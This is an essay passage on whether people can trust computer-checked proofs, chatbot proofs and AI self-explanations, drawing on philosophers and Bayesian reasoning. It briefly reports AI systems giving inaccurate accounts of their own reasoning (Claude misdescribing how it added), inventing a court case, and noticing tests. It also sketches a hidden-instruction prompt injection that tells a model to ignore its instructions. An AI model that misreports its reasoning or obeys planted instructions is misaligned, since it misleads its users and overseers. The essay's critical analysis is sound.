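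*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) sets out Tymoczko's argument. Traditionally, a proof convinces people, can be surveyed by a person, and can be written out formally. Nobody can survey the proof of the four color theorem, so mathematicians rely partly on a machine. Their confidence in it rests on evidence about its hardware and software, much as confidence in a telescope rests on evidence about its lenses. Tymoczko concluded that they know the theorem partly by experiment. If so, they have to give up the ideas that they know every theorem by reasoning alone and that mathematics is more certain than any science.

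Other philosophers replied quickly. Paul Teller said that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A professor's argument doesn't become a different kind of argument because a student can't follow it, and the same is true of a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker observed that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that trusting them means trusting that somebody calculated correctly.

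Appel answered that readers could get a copy of his program and check the inputs, and that anyone still worried could write and run their own. Simon's followers have no comparable way to check him. A chatbot is more like Simon than Appel's computer was, because it has a record of many successes and nobody can find its reasons by inspecting the network. People can ask it as many questions as they like, but they rely on the same authority for every answer.

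### Burge's reply

In 1998, the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that a belief based on a computer's proof can be as well founded as one based on a person's own reasoning. He compared the computer with memory. A mathematician working through a long proof may use a lemma they remember proving that morning. Nobody would expect them to test their memory first. Their reason for believing the lemma is the morning's proof, and memory only keeps it available.

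In *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Malmgren explains that Burge says the same about learning from other people. Burge calls both processes "purely preservative", meaning that they pass on a belief and whatever support it had, without adding any. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he later extended this work to computer-aided proofs.

Burge also distinguishes justification from entitlement, according to a review of *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. People have justification for a belief when they can cite good reasons for it. They can be entitled to a belief without citing any reasons, as most people are when they trust their memory. The entitlement lasts only until they have a stronger reason for doubt.

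This is a good defense of Appel and Haken. They knew the method their program followed and could have said at any point which case it was checking and how. The same defense works for Lean's kernel, which follows rules that a person could also follow, though much more slowly.

Burge's view is a poor defense of a chatbot's explanation. Nobody can say what reasoning a language model carried out before it wrote a sentence, so there may have been no reasoning for the sentence to preserve. Anyone who knows that chatbots produce fluent falsehoods also has a reason to doubt the explanation. On Burge's view, then, a mathematician can be entitled to believe the Riemann hypothesis if the kernel has checked a proof of it, but not to believe a chatbot's explanation of why it is true.

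### Trusting a record

A reader with reasons for doubt can still ask how often the source has been right. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend trust on this basis for computer simulations, such as those that forecast epidemics. A simulation is opaque to a person who can't access and survey all the steps that justify its result. Most simulations are opaque to everybody, because no human could follow so many steps.

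Durán and Formanek argue that people can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that most of what it leads people to believe is true. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow. If an unreliable machine makes a good cup, that was luck, and the drinker has little reason to expect the next one to be good.

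Since nobody can inspect every step, the evidence of reliability has to come from outside the simulation. They list four sources:

- **Verification and validation.** Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness.** They build several different models and see whether these agree.
- **History.** They look at earlier successes and failures.
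- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, because an expert's judgment can be idiosyncratic.

Researchers also need grounds for trusting these checks. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers gives worthless results if its generator doesn't produce random ones. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that this raises the question of where the chain of checks ends, but they don't answer it.

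Their view offers the best general case for trusting an opaque explainer, but chatbots don't yet have much of a track record. Researchers can validate explanations only when they have a known answer to compare them with. Van den Bulck and colleagues could count the wrong signs in narratives about loans and exams because they had the original table, but no one has a reference answer for why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

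Robustness is also harder to establish for chatbots. Durán and Formanek give the example of two epidemic models, one that follows simulated individuals in Italy and one that follows movement between whole populations. Because the models are so different, their agreement is evidence for the result. Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence, because even those from different companies share many of their errors.

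A high average can also hide low accuracy on the claims that matter most. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's claims about proofs are true, and 90% of its claims are about routine steps, where it is right 99% of the time. Routine steps then account for 89.1 true claims in every 100, which leaves 5.9 true claims among the ten about difficult steps. The chatbot is therefore right only 59% of the time about the steps a mathematician most wants explained.

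### Can a proof free readers from other people's word?

De Toffoli and Duede say that mathematicians value proofs because they provide "non-testimonial reasons" to believe a theorem. They accept that mathematicians constantly trust each other in practice, especially outside their own fields, but they think proof is special because anyone can in principle check one alone. A theorem that comes with 17 million unreadable lines seems to leave people with no reason to believe it except trust in a machine.

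The phrase "in principle" doesn't specify how much time the checker has. Each step of the Riemann proof follows a simple rule, so a person with unlimited time could check all 17 million lines with a pencil. If "in principle" allows for that, the Lean proof also gives reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. If it allows only a single working life, the Lean proof fails, but so do many accepted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, and Tanswell and Berg say that no individual could survey and comprehend it as a whole. Even the people who worked on it believe it contains many errors, though they expect experts to be able to fix them.

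De Toffoli and Duede could answer that people wrote and understood every part of the classification, even if nobody understood all of it. That difference matters for understanding, but a mathematician who uses the classification today still depends on other people's word for most of it. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) calls it "a convenient lie" when mathematicians boast that, unlike scientists, they don't depend on a community's agreement.

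Checking the reasons oneself isn't always enough either. In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked other mathematicians to verify a central theorem of his that he was unsure about. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) records that a group completed the formal verification in July 2022. Scholze had as much access to the reasons as anyone could, but the computer's check still gave him assurance he had lacked.

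De Toffoli and Duede are right about what people would lose if they stopped at the certificate, and their standard is also a good one for explanations. A chatbot's explanation gives readers only testimony if they accept it without checking, but it gives them non-testimonial reasons when they can work through the argument and confirm it, as Bryce Kerr did with the Landau–Siegel proof.

### Can checking rescue a language model's proof?

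Tanswell and Berg argue that a proof from a language model can never provide proper mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes, and that neither human nor formal checking solves the problem.

They accept that people could be almost certain of such a proof. They compare it to the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime by testing it against randomly chosen numbers. A number that isn't prime passes a single trial at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 20 trials is less than one in a trillion. Mathematicians rely on the test but don't count its result as a proof.

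Their main argument comes from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. A model learns from a finite number of examples, which always fit more than one rule, so no amount of past success can rule out that it learned the wrong one. It might have learned a rule that matches addition except for sums larger than any in its examples, or one that treats 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof.

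The same seems true of people, who also learn addition from a finite number of examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way. But language models already behave in strange and unpredictable ways.

That reply weakens the conclusion. If the worry is about how models behave, it should shrink as their behavior improves, so the argument no longer holds "however reliable" they become. The worry could instead be that a model might possibly be following a strange rule, but the same is true of a human mathematician.

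They argue against human checking using an idea from the writer Cory Doctorow. In a "centaur", a person does the thinking with a machine's help. In a "reverse centaur", a person checks a machine's work for mistakes, which people do badly, especially when mistakes are rare. Mathematicians have learned where human authors tend to go wrong, but a language model can make a mistake anywhere, even in the standard phrases that experts skim, and its prose sounds authoritative throughout.

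This is a serious practical problem for long proofs, but it isn't a reason to say "never", because once someone has followed every step of a short proof, its origin no longer matters. Banks went through the argument about Landau–Siegel zeros line by line, so it would be odd to say he still lacks mathematical justification just because Claude wrote the first draft.

On formal checking, Tanswell and Berg mostly consider the case where a language model translates a written proof into a language such as Lean. If Lean rejects the result, the error may be in the translation. If Lean accepts it, the translation may be trivial or no longer match the original. A dishonest author could also hide a sentence in the paper telling the model to ignore its instructions and produce an easier proof. Someone would have to check the translation, which would make them a reverse centaur again.

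All of this matters when people want to know whether the written proof is right, but much less when they want to know whether the theorem is true. In the Riemann case, the kernel checked the formal proof itself. A model that had learned a strange version of addition could not have got a false step past the kernel, and instructions written in English would not have affected the check. People still have to read the formal statement themselves.

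Tanswell and Berg's case is much stronger against written explanations. An explanation is a translation that no kernel checks, so readers must look for rare mistakes in fluent prose. Better models would make the mistakes rarer, and so perhaps harder to notice. Tanswell and Berg consider the centaur approach more promising. A mathematician who takes an idea from a chatbot and works out the proof alone is following that approach.

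### Is it circular to trust a system's account of itself?

The most direct objection to self-explanations is that they are circular:

1. A system's explanation is supposed to be a reason to trust the system.
2. The explanation is true only if the system is trustworthy.
3. A reason that depends on its own conclusion can't support that conclusion.
4. Therefore the explanation adds nothing.

People sometimes want an explanation of a result they already trust. Readers of a guide to the Riemann proof already know the theorem is true and want to understand it. But a patient who asks a medical chatbot why it suspects a particular disease may well be deciding whether to believe it.

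An explanation can be true even if the chatbot giving it is untrustworthy. A very poor chatbot could correctly say that a number isn't prime because it is the product of two smaller numbers, and a single multiplication would confirm this. When people have no other way to check a claim, whether they should believe it depends on how trustworthy the chatbot is. A chatbot can also be trustworthy about its answers but not about its explanations. For example, Claude correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95 but was wrong about how it had added them.

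If wrong answers tend to come with less convincing explanations, a convincing explanation is some evidence that the system is right, even though it comes from the system itself. The claim that a reason can't support a conclusion it depends on is correct when the explanation would be equally convincing whether or not the system was right. For example, a listener learns nothing when a stranger says "I'm honest", because a liar would say the same.

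Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a system's answers are right 80% of the time, and its explanations convince readers in 95% of the cases where it is right and 80% of the cases where it is wrong. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right, and 76 of those come with a convincing explanation. Of the 20 wrong answers, 16 do. The chance that an answer with a convincing explanation is right is therefore:

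(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.76 / 0.92 = 0.83

So the explanation raises the reader's confidence from 80% to only 83%. Now suppose the reader uses an independent check instead, which right answers pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the answer is right is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.01), or 99%. The table also shows what happens when an explanation fails to convince or an answer fails the check:

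| Evidence | Succeeds if the answer is right | Succeeds if the answer is wrong | Chance the answer is right after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that convinces equally often either way | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Explanation in the example | 95% | 80% | 83% | 50% |
| Independent check | 95% | 5% | 99% | 17% |

The circularity argument is fully correct only in the first row. In the second row, it is nearly correct about convincing explanations, but an unconvincing explanation is quite informative because it lowers the chance that the answer is correct from 80% to 50%. Readers can therefore learn more from an explanation by looking for reasons to reject the answer than by waiting to feel reassured.

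The independent check does so much better because wrong answers rarely pass it, while both kinds of evidence succeed equally often when the answer is right. A company that trains its chatbot to sound more convincing will probably make its wrong answers more convincing too, which makes its explanations more like the evidence in the first row.

Readers can do even worse than that. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people who saw an explanation accepted 78% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones. If those rates applied to the system in the example, the answers readers accepted would be right 79% of the time, compared with 80% for all answers. The experiment used questions that most people get wrong, so this isn't typical, but it shows that feeling convinced can be evidence against an answer.

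### What lets a self-explanation count

A system's explanation of itself can be good evidence if it makes predictions that people can test without trusting the system, and if a false explanation would probably fail the tests.

Suppose a model rejects a 58-year-old job applicant and explains that the applicant lacks a safety certificate, but the applicant suspects that age was the reason. If the explanation is right, adding the certificate should change the decision, and changing the age to 35 should not. An auditor can test both changes without believing anything the model wrote about itself. Suppose also that a true explanation passes both tests 90% of the time, since models are somewhat inconsistent, and a false one passes both 10% of the time. An auditor who began with even odds that the explanation was true would be 90% confident in it after it passed both tests.

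These tests show only that the certificate mattered in this application and that the age didn't. They don't show how the model weighed the rest of the application or whether it treats other older applicants fairly. The auditor would need more cases for that. The auditor should also choose the tests after reading the explanation. The altered applications should look real because models can sometimes detect tests.

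We can't use a test to choose between explanations that predict the same result. Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 predicts correct sums, as does the true account, so researchers had to run tests inside the network to show that the claim was false.

Descriptions of internal states can meet the same standard, as did the ones that led researchers to the faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies. The researchers could recognize the faulty data without trusting the descriptions, and they probably would have found none if their guess had been wrong.

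An explanation that meets this standard helps only if somebody runs the test. The New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had made up was real, when he could have searched a legal database instead.
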